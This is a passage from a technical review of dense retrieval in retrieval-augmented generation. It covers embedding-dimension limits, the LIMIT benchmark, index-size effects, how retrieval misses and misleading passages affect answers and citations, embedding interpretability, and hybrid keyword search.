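In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found that the largest possible margin for retrieving sets of $k$ passages from a corpus of $n$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Reaching a margin of that order takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(n/k)$. For sets of 100 passages, a corpus a thousand times the size of DPR's would need only about 56% more dimensions. They think this explains why vectors with around a thousand numbers work for enormous corpora.

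*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of questions and documents for which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank every relevant document above the irrelevant ones. Models that keep several vectors per document need only polynomial size. On ANDOR, the benchmark the paper introduces, single-vector models did poorly and barely improved with training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out that Weller and colleagues had suggested an advantage for multiple vectors without proving it.

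### Vectors without any text

Weller and colleagues also tested for the limit experimentally. They assigned random vectors to a set of passages and to one question for every possible pair of passages, then trained the vectors directly on the correct answers. No text was involved, so training could give the vectors any values. They added passages until training could no longer produce vectors that retrieved the correct pair for every question.

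| Dimensions | Passages at the limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fitted to these results and extended to the sizes of real embeddings gives 1.7 million passages for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. DPR's corpus is about twelve times larger than the 768-dimension figure. But the measurements stop at 45 dimensions, and 768 is about 17 times that.

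The curve also understates what is geometrically possible. Suitable vectors of length 1 exist in five dimensions for any number of passages, but training in five dimensions failed beyond 14 passages. That experiment used InfoNCE, essentially DPR's loss, which compares a question's passages with one another. Bangachev and colleagues repeated it with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each question-passage pair separately as a match or not. Training then succeeded in close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of passages.

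Weller and colleagues reply that developers of text retrievers almost never use the sigmoid loss because it performs worse on text. That is a fair point about current practice, but it means the 1.7 million figure is specific to one training method. The sigmoid-loss experiment also leaves out language, so it can't show how well a real retriever would do.

### Who likes quokkas?

To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short descriptions of invented people, each listing up to about 50 things the person likes (a shortened example is "Ovid Rahm likes Quokkas and Rabbits"). Each of the 1,000 questions asks who likes one thing, and exactly two people do. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, just enough to give each question a different pair. A small version contains only those 46 descriptions.

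The table shows recall, the share of relevant descriptions that a system returned among its top 2, 20 or 100 results. Each single-vector model uses its full number of dimensions.

| System | Full, top 2 | Full, top 100 | Small, top 2 | Small, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (4,096 dimensions) | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GritLM (4,096) | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% | 87.9% |
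| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096) | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic (1,024) | 0.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% | 76.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% | 100% |

These results are very poor for such easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 descriptions. Scores on ordinary retrieval benchmarks did not predict the poor results. Of the six single-vector models tested, Qwen3 Embedding scored best on BEIR, a benchmark of many different retrieval tasks, but second-worst on LIMIT.

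A shortage of dimensions can't explain the failure on the small version. In Weller and colleagues' experiment with free vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 passages. Models with the same 4,096 dimensions also scored from 19.0% to 54.3% on the top two results. Shortening the vectors did lower the scores, but many of these models weren't trained to work with shortened vectors. Weller and colleagues concede that the small version points to weaknesses other than the number of dimensions.

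### Unfamiliar text or a deeper problem?

Retrievers may do poorly here because they are rarely trained on texts like these. Unlike most Wikipedia passages, a list of 50 unrelated likes has no main topic. To test this explanation, Weller and colleagues trained a retriever on about 2,000 similar examples about other items. Its recall in the top ten rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, recall reached nearly 100%, so the retriever could memorize the answers.

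In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding version, training on 70% of LIMIT's questions, which together covered all 46 relevant people. Qwen3 Embedding, a single-vector model, learned the training questions perfectly but reached a recall of 6.8% on the rest. A multi-vector model trained on the same questions reached 99.8%. The single-vector model had seen the descriptions and the form of the questions, so unfamiliar text alone seems a poor explanation for its low recall. It hadn't learned to match an item's name in a new question with the same name in a list.

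LIMIT favors systems that match exact words. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes the benchmark's notion of similarity as lexical, meaning that it depends on wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and it did worse than most of the single-vector models. Qwen3 Embedding's score fell by 38.9%. BM25's success on LIMIT therefore doesn't mean it would find a passage that says "villain" when the query says "bad guy".

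### Do real questions need arbitrary combinations?

Most questions in existing datasets don't require combinations of documents like LIMIT's. For each question, Weller and colleagues added up how much its relevant documents overlap with those of every other question. The total averaged 28.5 for LIMIT, 0.6 for a dataset of searches with detailed instructions, and zero for Natural Questions, where no two test questions share a relevant passage.

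When each question has one relevant passage, even two-dimensional vectors can be enough. If all passage vectors have the same length, a question vector identical to a passage's vector ranks that passage first. RAG systems also fetch 20 or 100 passages, so the relevant ones don't have to rank at the very top. Weller and colleagues do not prove anything about this looser requirement, but the best single-vector model still found only 18.9% of LIMIT's relevant descriptions in its top 100 results.

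They reply that people now expect retrievers to handle more complicated requests. One existing dataset includes the query "Moths or Insects or Arthropods of Guadeloupe", and a user can join almost any two subjects with "and" or "or". As such requests become more common, retrievers will have to return more combinations of documents that have little else in common. This is a plausible forecast of how people will use retrievers, but the theorems don't establish how soon a vector of 768 or 4,096 numbers would fall short.

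Wikum and colleagues tested whether the geometry of passage vectors limits retrieval on existing benchmarks. They kept each corpus's passage vectors fixed and, for each test question, computed a vector that would rank the relevant passages as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the computed vectors found at least 95% of the relevant passages, even with a small model that produces 768-dimensional vectors. Real question encoders rarely found more than 50%, and often found less than 25%.

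The 95% is a generous ceiling, because the procedure is given the answers when it picks the question vector. For a question with one relevant passage, it could copy that passage's vector and succeed even if all the passage vectors were random. A real encoder has only the question's words, so it can find the right vector only if the passage vectors are arranged in a way that makes it predictable from those words. Failures may therefore be due as much to the passage encoder as to the question encoder. In Sciavolino and colleagues' experiments on rare names, training the passage encoder helped more than training the question encoder on questions about birthplaces.

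Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good question encoder can exist and still be practically impossible to learn. In their constructed task, the correct passage depends on whether the question contains an odd or even number of certain hidden keywords, so changing one word can change which passage is correct. A small neural network could represent this rule, but any method that learns only from averages over the training examples, as ordinary training roughly does, would need exponentially many examples to do better than chance. Real searches are far more regular, so the proof shows only that such tasks exist.

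Evidence from online shopping gives more weight to the number of dimensions. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions, based on a manual analysis. Easy searches stopped improving at 32 dimensions, while hard ones needed 256. But it's difficult to tell by inspection whether a search failed because there were too few dimensions or because training used them badly, and the results of Wikum and colleagues suggest the second cause is common.

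### Wrong matches in a growing corpus

A larger corpus can hurt retrieval even when each question has only one relevant passage. In *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, Reimers and Gurevych (2020) start from the probability $p$ that one irrelevant passage outscores the relevant one. If the passages are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so in a corpus of $n$ passages is

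$$1 - (1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

Suppose $p$ is one in ten million. The chance that a wrong passage ranks first is then about 1% with 100,000 passages and about 88% with DPR's 21 million.

More dimensions make $p$ smaller. If all vectors are points on a sphere and the relevant passage is 60 degrees from the question, an irrelevant passage outscores it by landing within 60 degrees of the question. That region covers a third of a circle, a quarter of the surface of an ordinary sphere, and almost none of the sphere in 768 dimensions. Real vectors, however, crowd into a small part of the space. If they were spread evenly over the sphere, wrong matches of this kind would practically never happen.

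Reimers and Gurevych measured the effect on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries and web passages. They began with the 7,433 relevant passages and added randomly chosen passages until the index held 8.8 million. A question scored 100 points if its relevant passage came first, 50 if it came second, 33 if third, and so on, with zero below tenth place. The table gives the average scores.

| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
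|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| 128 dimensions, no hard negatives | 87.5 | 68.6 | 39.8 | 15.7 |
| 768 dimensions, no hard negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| 128 dimensions, hard negatives | 90.3 | 77.9 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| 768 dimensions, hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

Dense retrieval trained without hard negatives clearly beats BM25 in the small index but loses that lead in the full one. A developer who tests only on a small corpus could therefore choose the wrong retriever for a large one. In the full index, increasing the vector dimension from 128 to 768 added one or two points, while training with hard negatives added about eleven.

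Some of the decline is probably an artifact, because MS MARCO usually marks only one passage per question as relevant and the added passages may include other good answers. To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with random strings of letters and spaces. With 100,000 strings, the 768-dimension model trained on hard negatives ranked a random string above the relevant passage for 2.1% of questions. With 100 million strings, this rose to 7.0%. For the 128-dimension model, it rose from 2.9% to 8.1%. BM25 never ranked a random string above the relevant passage, because random strings hardly ever contain the question's words.

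These errors grew much more slowly than the formula predicts. If every question had the same chance of failing, an error rate of 2.1% with 100,000 strings would rise to nearly 100% with 100 million. Instead, only a minority of questions seem to be vulnerable to nonsense strings.

By contrast, DPR was vulnerable mainly to random strings with real Wikipedia titles. These outranked the relevant passage for 12.1% of questions, whereas strings with random titles did so for only 0.5%, even when there were 100 million of them. DPR evidently gives the title so much weight that a passage with the right one can outrank the relevant passage without containing a meaningful sentence.

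### When smaller vectors do better

Larger vectors can represent more, but a trained retriever doesn't necessarily use the extra dimensions well. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained BERT models and a newer model family with vectors from a fraction of the usual size up to 16 times as large. On searches like those in training, larger vectors kept improving results, but by less and less. On searches unlike the training data, results were less predictable, and larger vectors did worse on some tasks.

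Zuo and Khashabi (2026), in *More Than Efficiency*, found that shrinking existing vectors often improves them for a new subject area. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors of the new area's questions. They then kept the top 90% of directions and projected both questions and passages onto them, which requires no labeled answers or retraining. This improved the ranking in 95 of 126 combinations (75.4%) of nine retrievers and 14 datasets. When they chose the directions from questions and passages together, the ranking improved in only 56.3% of combinations.

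Their explanation is that the discarded directions mostly reflect the retriever's original training data or noise. Questions are a better guide than documents to which directions to keep, because documents also vary in style and in topics nobody asks about. Where the method helped, it usually kept helping until only about half the dimensions remained.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern the best possible vectors for a given table of questions and passages. An existing retriever's vectors are far from the best possible, so the gain from removing a misleading direction can outweigh the loss of capacity. The procedure also subtracts the average question vector, which itself changes the cosine similarities, so the smaller size may not account for all of the improvement. Thirteen of the 14 datasets had fewer than 26,000 documents, which makes them a weak test of the large indexes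 that worried Reimers and Gurevych. On a set of programming problems, the method lowered the scores of six of the nine retrievers, four of them by more than 10%.

Average scores can also hide changes in which passages a system returns. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* (2026) examines a different kind of compression, which keeps the dimensions but stores each of a model's numbers in four bits. The compressed models kept 98.7% to 100.4% of their original ranking scores. Yet 13% to 22% of the top ten documents changed, and for about half the queries the tenth document dropped out of the list. An operator who compresses a model this way could change many of the sources users see without noticing a drop in the benchmark score.

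## How does information lost in a vector affect the answer and its sources?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues introduce their study with the claim that what an embedding retains from a document "constrains" how far retrieval can make a system factual and transparent. The claim depends on four premises:

1. Embeddings omit some of a passage's facts, or hold them in a form that the score hardly uses.
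2. The retriever therefore picks different passages than it otherwise would.
3. Different passages lead the generator to different answers.
4. The sources that a reader sees come from the passages the retriever picked.

Their experiments support the first two premises. When they removed gender information from the vectors, rankings got worse only for questions that depend on gender. But they studied the retriever alone and left the effect on hallucination to future work. They point out that in a full system, the retrieved text would have to compete with the language model's existing probabilities. Evidence for the third premise has to come from other studies. The fourth is true by design in a system that cites only retrieved passages, but not in one that lets the model write references from memory.

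### The generator reads the text

The system stores the full text of every passage alongside its vector, so information lost in the vector is still in the passage. The generator receives the full text of each passage that ranks high enough. Even if a question about suffrage fails to retrieve the biography of Mary Somerville, a question about her astronomy can still retrieve it, and the generator can then use the sentence on suffrage as easily as any other. The document's title, link and date are also stored separately from the vector, so encoding doesn't change them.

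Some of the systems that Lewis and colleagues contrast with RAG give the generator vectors instead of text. In those systems, a fact missing from the vector would be unavailable to the generator too.

In RAG, a bad vector can make a fact hard to find, but it can't garble the fact. The harm depends partly on how many passages state the fact. If the retriever has an independent 60% chance of finding each passage, it misses a fact stated in one passage 40% of the time and a fact stated in three passages 6.4% of the time. Real misses aren't independent, because the same kind of detail may be missing from all three vectors. Even so, facts that the corpus states only once are surely the most likely to be missed, and many of them concern the rare names that dense retrievers already handle badly.

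### Three failures on one question

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The wage was $9.00 an hour then and rose to $10.00 on January 1, 2016. Deng and colleagues found that sentences with neighboring numbers have almost identical vectors, so a dense retriever could easily confuse the two dates.

The search might return only passages on the history of California's labor laws, with no figure for 2015. The generator can then decline to answer, answer from its weights or guess. If its weights produce "$9.00", the answer is right, but a reader won't find it in the sources. A guess will look researched because the sources listed with it are real pages on the right topic.

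Suppose a user asks for the minimum wage in 2015, and the search returns a passage saying that it was $10.00 on January 1, 2016. The passage is true, but the generator answers "$10.00" for 2015 and links to it. The link correctly identifies the source of the figure, and a reader who searches the page for "$10.00" will find it, but will notice the mistake only by comparing the dates. When two people share a name, even a careful comparison may not help. A passage saying that John Smith was born in Leeds seems to support the answer "John Smith was born in Leeds", even if the user meant a different John Smith.

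In the third case, the search finds the correct passage for 2015 but misses one explaining that cities could set higher minimums and that San Francisco's was $11.05 on that day. The answer "$9.00" is correct for the state and has a good source, but it would mislead someone who worked in San Francisco. Checking the citation can't reveal the problem, because the cited passage supports the answer.

### How accuracy depends on the retriever

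Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the retriever finds a useful passage, $a$ the generator's accuracy on those questions, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot b$$

As a made-up example, let $r$ be 0.8, $a$ 0.85 and $b$ 0.3. Accuracy is then 0.68 + 0.06, or 74%. Increasing $r$ to 0.9 raises accuracy to 79.5%. Each additional point of $r$ adds $a - b$ points of accuracy, here 0.55, so retrieval failures reduce accuracy the most when the generator does well with a useful passage and badly without one.

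Accuracy can also rise while fewer answers have a useful source. In this example, 68% of the answers are correct with a useful passage and 6% are correct without one, for an accuracy of 74%. Suppose another system has a weaker retriever, but its generator is correct much more often without a useful passage, so that $r$ is 0.5, $a$ is still 0.85 and $b$ is 0.7. Its accuracy is 77.5%, but only 42.5% of its answers are correct with a useful passage. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose this system, even though its users could check far fewer of the answers.

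*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reports $a$ and $b$ for eight language models, measured on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. The retriever had to find the cited web pages. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for two smaller models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy with useful passages ($a$) | Accuracy without ($b$) |
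|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | IRB | 82.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | IRB | 76.2% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | IRB | 69.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 86.4% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Natural Questions | 56.7% | 12.8% |

The columns differ by 27 to 47 points, but not all of the difference is due to the passages. Questions whose sources are hard to find are probably harder in other ways too. Amiraz and colleagues also included deliberately misleading passages in their tests, which probably lowered $b$.

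The figures from Do and colleagues may have the opposite problem. Do and colleagues count retrieval as correct only if the top five documents include every page the question was based on, so an "incorrect" result can still contain part of the evidence, or another page with the answer. GPT-5 correctly answered less than 42% of all the questions without documents, but 55.4% of those for which retrieval was incorrect, so many of the "incorrect" documents probably helped.

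In this test, having retrieved passages improved accuracy more than having the better model. On questions with English sources, GPT-5 alone answered 41.9% correctly and Llama 4 Scout 8.5%. With retrieved documents, GPT-5 reached 84.9% and Llama 4 Scout 76.0%. Do and colleagues conclude that developers will now usually gain more for their money by improving the retriever than by using a larger generator.

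### Changing the retriever

Lewis and colleagues tested the third premise more directly by running RAG with different retrievers. The table shows RAG-Sequence's results on development questions. The last column is for FEVER, where the system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC | FEVER |
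|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8% | 44.1% | 36.6% | 33.8% | 75.1% |
| DPR, fixed | 41.2% | 52.1% | 41.8% | 52.6% | 72.9% |
| DPR, question encoder trained further | 44.0% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 53.4% | 74.5% |

On Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with the fully trained DPR raised the share of correct answers by 12.2 points. Fixed DPR accounts for 9.4 of these points, and the formula predicts that gain fairly closely. The top-20 accuracies from Karpukhin and colleagues, 78.4% for DPR and 59.1% for BM25, are rough values for $r$, and RAG's 11.8% accuracy when no passage contained the answer gives $b$. Fixed DPR answered 41.2% of questions correctly, which implies that $a$ is about 49%. With these values, the formula predicts 34.0% for BM25, compared with the actual 31.8%.

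It works less well for CuratedTREC, where the gap between BM25 and fixed DPR is almost 19 points. A difference in $r$ can change accuracy by at most the same amount, and Karpukhin and colleagues found a retrieval gap of only about 9 points when they trained DPR on that set alone, so swapping the retrievers probably changed more than $r$. RAG weights passages by the retriever's scores, and BM25's scores may have given the best passages too little weight. The generator was also presumably trained on the passages each retriever fetched, and Longpre and colleagues found that generators trained with a poor retriever rely more on memory.

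BM25 did slightly better than DPR on FEVER. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because FEVER's claims center on named people, places and things, which suit a search for matching words. The choice of retriever also made little difference to the quiz clues, since almost any fact about the subject can serve as a clue. RAG-Token scored 22.3 with BM25, 21.7 with fixed DPR and 22.6 with trained DPR on a scale that compares the model's clue with a human-written one.

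FEVER also gives some evidence about sources, because its annotators recorded which Wikipedia articles contain the evidence for each claim. RAG's top result came from one of these articles for 71% of claims, and at least one of its top ten results did for 90%. For the other 10%, a citation to any of those ten results couldn't have matched the annotators' articles, although another article may have contained the same evidence.

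### When the passages fall short

A generator could limit the damage from a failed search by answering "I don't know". In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how often models do this. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

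Under this definition, a passage can be sufficient context even if the answer it gives is false. For example, a passage that wrongly puts California's minimum wage in 2015 at $10.00 is sufficient context for a question about that wage. An operator can therefore check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but the check won't detect a false source. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this check, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

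They then sorted the questions from three datasets by whether the context was sufficient. In Musique, where each question requires combining several facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions tested, even though the dataset comes with its own supporting texts. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong and the model hadn't declined to answer. The models often hallucinated when the context was insufficient, especially the smallest, Gemma 27B. The models also made mistakes with sufficient context, so perfect retrieval wouldn't have eliminated all the errors.

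Adding passages made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this change is desirable, since the passages let the models answer more questions correctly. But Joren and colleagues suspect that even unhelpful context makes a model more confident.

Even with insufficient context, the models answered correctly 35–62% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. They had learned many of these answers in training and could guess others, such as those to yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the passages supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages name the actresses in the film but not their roles in the series. A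 model that learned the roles in training can answer correctly and cite a passage about the film, but that passage supports only half of the reasoning.

Newer models seem better at recognizing a failed search. When retrieval went from correct to incorrect in the tests by Do and colleagues, GPT-5's share of wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%, while its share of unattempted questions rose from 1.8% to 26.5%. GPT-5 mini gave slightly fewer wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout, which doesn't reason at length before answering, saw its share of wrong answers rise from 25.7% to 36.6%. The prompt encouraged all the models to say "I don't know", so they may decline less often in a product without that instruction. A failed search often returns documents that are obviously about something else, and these are easier to reject than a passage about the right subject in the wrong year.

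### Passages that are almost right

Wang and colleagues tested this harder case with 959 multiple-choice questions, about two fifths of them on state minimum wages. Each question came with three short texts. One gave the correct answer, one gave a true fact about a different date, place or person, and one falsely applied that fact to the question. In the California example, the second text would give the minimum wage for 2016, and the third would give the same figure for 2015. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions, which included an option for insufficient information. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer that the text suggested, counting only questions it had answered correctly without any text.

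| Text supplied | True fact, wrong date, place or person | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| That text alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct text first, then that text | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| That text first, then the correct text | 1.4% | 38.1% |

One model, OLMo 2, was misled 72.8% of the time, which raised the average to 29.3%. The other five averaged 20.6%. The rate also varied with the kind of mismatch, from 73.6% for different people or things with the same name to 7.6% for one set of questions where the text was about the wrong place. The models chose from five fixed options without reasoning first, so current commercial systems may do much better.

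These results show why it matters whether the correct passage reaches the generator. When the generator had the correct passage, a true passage about the wrong year caused almost no errors. A retriever that fetches both therefore mostly avoids this problem, even if it can't tell them apart. With false passages, the order may matter too. RAG systems often list passages by rank, so a vector that puts the false passage above the correct one could cause an error even when the generator receives both. In this test, however, the first text was also the closest to the question, so the effect could come from that closeness rather than from being first.

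Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each true but mismatched text applied to the question. The models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, although every text stated its date, place or subject. Even on questions where they identified the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when answering from that text alone. Telling the models to use only applicable text cut these errors from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also stopped them from answering most questions they could otherwise answer, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

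A passage can also do harm without containing any answer to the question. Amiraz and colleagues measure this by giving a model a question and an irrelevant passage, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage $p$ on question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

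They then added passages with an effect above 0.8 to prompts that already contained the right passage. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Passages with an effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy much less. The same passages also tended to mislead all the models, so replacing one model with another may not help much.

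In one example, the question is which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write a second passage, which says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. If a system cited the second passage for this answer, a reader who opened the link would find the answer described as a misconception.

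Better retrievers can make this problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that the highest-ranked irrelevant passages were the most distracting, and that adding a re-ranker made those near the top even more distracting. Apparently, the irrelevant passages that a good retriever ranks highly are also likely to mislead a language model. In the formula, raising $r$ can lower $b$, and it can lower $a$ if distracting passages arrive along with the useful one. The overall effect can still be positive. Do and colleagues found that re-ranking consistently increased the share of correct answers.

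Other studies find that bad passages do harm even when good ones are retrieved too. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when conflicting passages were added to the ordinary search results. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 dropped more of their correct answers even when only one of three passages was wrong. The misleading passages also made the wrong answers seem more credible.

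Fayyaz and colleagues tested how a retriever's preferences affect the final answer. They added a sentence with a plausible but false answer to their documents that repeat a name without answering the question. The retrievers preferred these documents to the ones with the correct answer in every case. With the correct documents, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. With the false ones, the GPT-4o models did up to 34% worse than with no document at all. The documents were as artificial as in their other tests, but the experiment traces an error from the vectors to the answer, which few others do.

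### Why did the retriever pick this passage?

A list of sources doesn't show which other passages were nearly retrieved or why they were left out. If the list has no passage about San Francisco, a reader can't tell whether the corpus lacks one or the retriever ranked it too low.

A BM25 score is a sum over words, so a user can be shown how much each word added. For "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", "lord" and "rings" added to the Baker passage's score, and "bad" and "guy" added nothing. Seeing this, the user might try "villain" instead of "bad guy", although matching words don't show that a passage answers the question.

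A dot product is also a sum, with one term for each position in the vectors, but the individual terms have no fixed meaning. Suppose a question has the vector (1, 0) and a passage has (2, 1). The score is 2, all from the first position. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 2.12). The score is still 2, but 0.5 now comes from the first position and 1.5 from the second. Rotating every vector in the system this way would keep all the rankings the same but change how much each position contributes to the scores.

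Researchers have tried to explain the scores in terms that people can understand. Fayyaz and colleagues used a method called DecompX, which splits a vector into parts that come from the individual tokens of the text. If the question's vector is the sum of parts $q_i$ and the passage's vector is the sum of parts $p_j$, the score splits into one contribution for each pair of tokens:

$$q \cdot p = \sum_i \sum_j q_i \cdot p_j$$

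This comes closest to BM25's list of matching words. In one example, it showed that "esteban gomez" in the question failed to match "estevao gomes" in the passage, and that the words of the answer contributed less than the repeated name.

Other methods try to explain the retriever by imitating its rankings. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) describes two of them. One looks for a keyword query that makes an ordinary keyword search reproduce the dense retriever's ranking. The other trains a simple model to predict the ranking from properties such as word frequency and document length. Park and colleagues object that such methods only approximate the retriever's behavior and don't explain the vectors.

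They used a sparse autoencoder instead, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features chosen from a much larger set. Theirs had 32 times as many features as the vector has numbers, but used only about 32 features for each text. A language model then read the passages in which each feature was strongest and wrote a description of that feature. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature was described as "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

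People could use these descriptions to predict the retriever's rankings. Given the features of a question and two passages, people in 90–94% of cases correctly picked the passage that the retriever ranked higher. They also matched a set of features to the right passage among ten candidates 94% of the time.

However, these explanations leave out some of the information the retriever uses. When Park and colleagues searched with the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals, the average score on MS MARCO fell from 41.1 to 32.8, on the same 100-point scale that Reimers and Gurevych used. Using 128 features per text raised the score to 37.1 but made individual features harder to interpret. The missing information could well include the names and dates that distinguish two similar passages, though the researchers didn't test this.

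Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, reduced this loss by training the features for retrieval as well as for rebuilding the vectors. Retrieval with these features kept nearly all of the original accuracy. Changing the features could also make retrieval favor documents with a particular perspective, which is good evidence that the features influence the ranking rather than merely correlate with it.

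Such methods can also help explain why a retriever missed a passage. In Park and colleagues' test, some pairs included a correct passage that the retriever had ranked below 1,000th place, and people predicted these rankings just as well. An operator who knows a document is missing from the results could use the features to find out why, but a user who sees only the list of sources would first have to know that the document exists.

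## Which changes to retrieval and checking make up for the losses?

An operator who knows why a retriever missed a passage can change how the system searches. Another option is to leave the search unchanged and try to catch unsupported answers before a reader relies on them.

### Adding keyword search

Dense retrieval has trouble with rare names, and BM25 has trouble with synonyms, so a system that runs both can find passages that one of them would miss. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 post on the company's engineering blog, gives the example of someone searching a support database for "Error code TS-999". An embedding model might return general pages about error codes, while BM25 looks for that exact string.

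BM25 scores and dot products have different scales, so the system needs a rule for merging the two lists. Karpukhin and colleagues took the top 2,000 passages from each search and ranked them all by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dot product. The table shows the resulting top-20 accuracy.

| Question set | BM25 | DPR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 71.5% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
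| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 73.2% | 71.0% |

The combination of BM25 and DPR did about two points worse than DPR alone on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, where BM25 was furthest behind. A fixed weight gives BM25 the same influence on every question, including those where its ranking is bad. Part of the loss may come from the weak BM25 results in the original paper, since Ma and colleagues found that DPR gained from the combination when they used their better BM25.

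Another common rule, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each passage's rank in each list:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{c + \text{rank}_r(p)}$$

The sum covers the retrievers $r$ that returned the passage, and $c$ is a constant, often 60. A passage that BM25 ranks first and the dense retriever doesn't return scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that both rank 60th scores 2/120, or 0.0167, so it ranks higher. The rule can therefore give a low rank to a passage with a rare name that only BM25 found, even though BM25 was supposed to contribute such passages.

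A weak second retriever also adds little. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two retrievers, alone and combined, on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The better retriever scored 37.6 out of 100 on nDCG@10, and the weaker, dense one scored 28.6. Combining them with reciprocal rank fusion scored 35.9, and a weighted sum scored 37.6, the same as the better one alone.

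Adding keyword search takes little time. In the same study, BM25 took about 7 milliseconds per question, and merging the two lists of results took about 10. Adding it doesn't help when neither search finds the passage, which may happen when a question describes a rare name in other words.

### Re-ranking

A re-ranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can use details that the passage's vector lacks or that the dot product does not reflect. However, it is only fast enough for a shortlist of passages.

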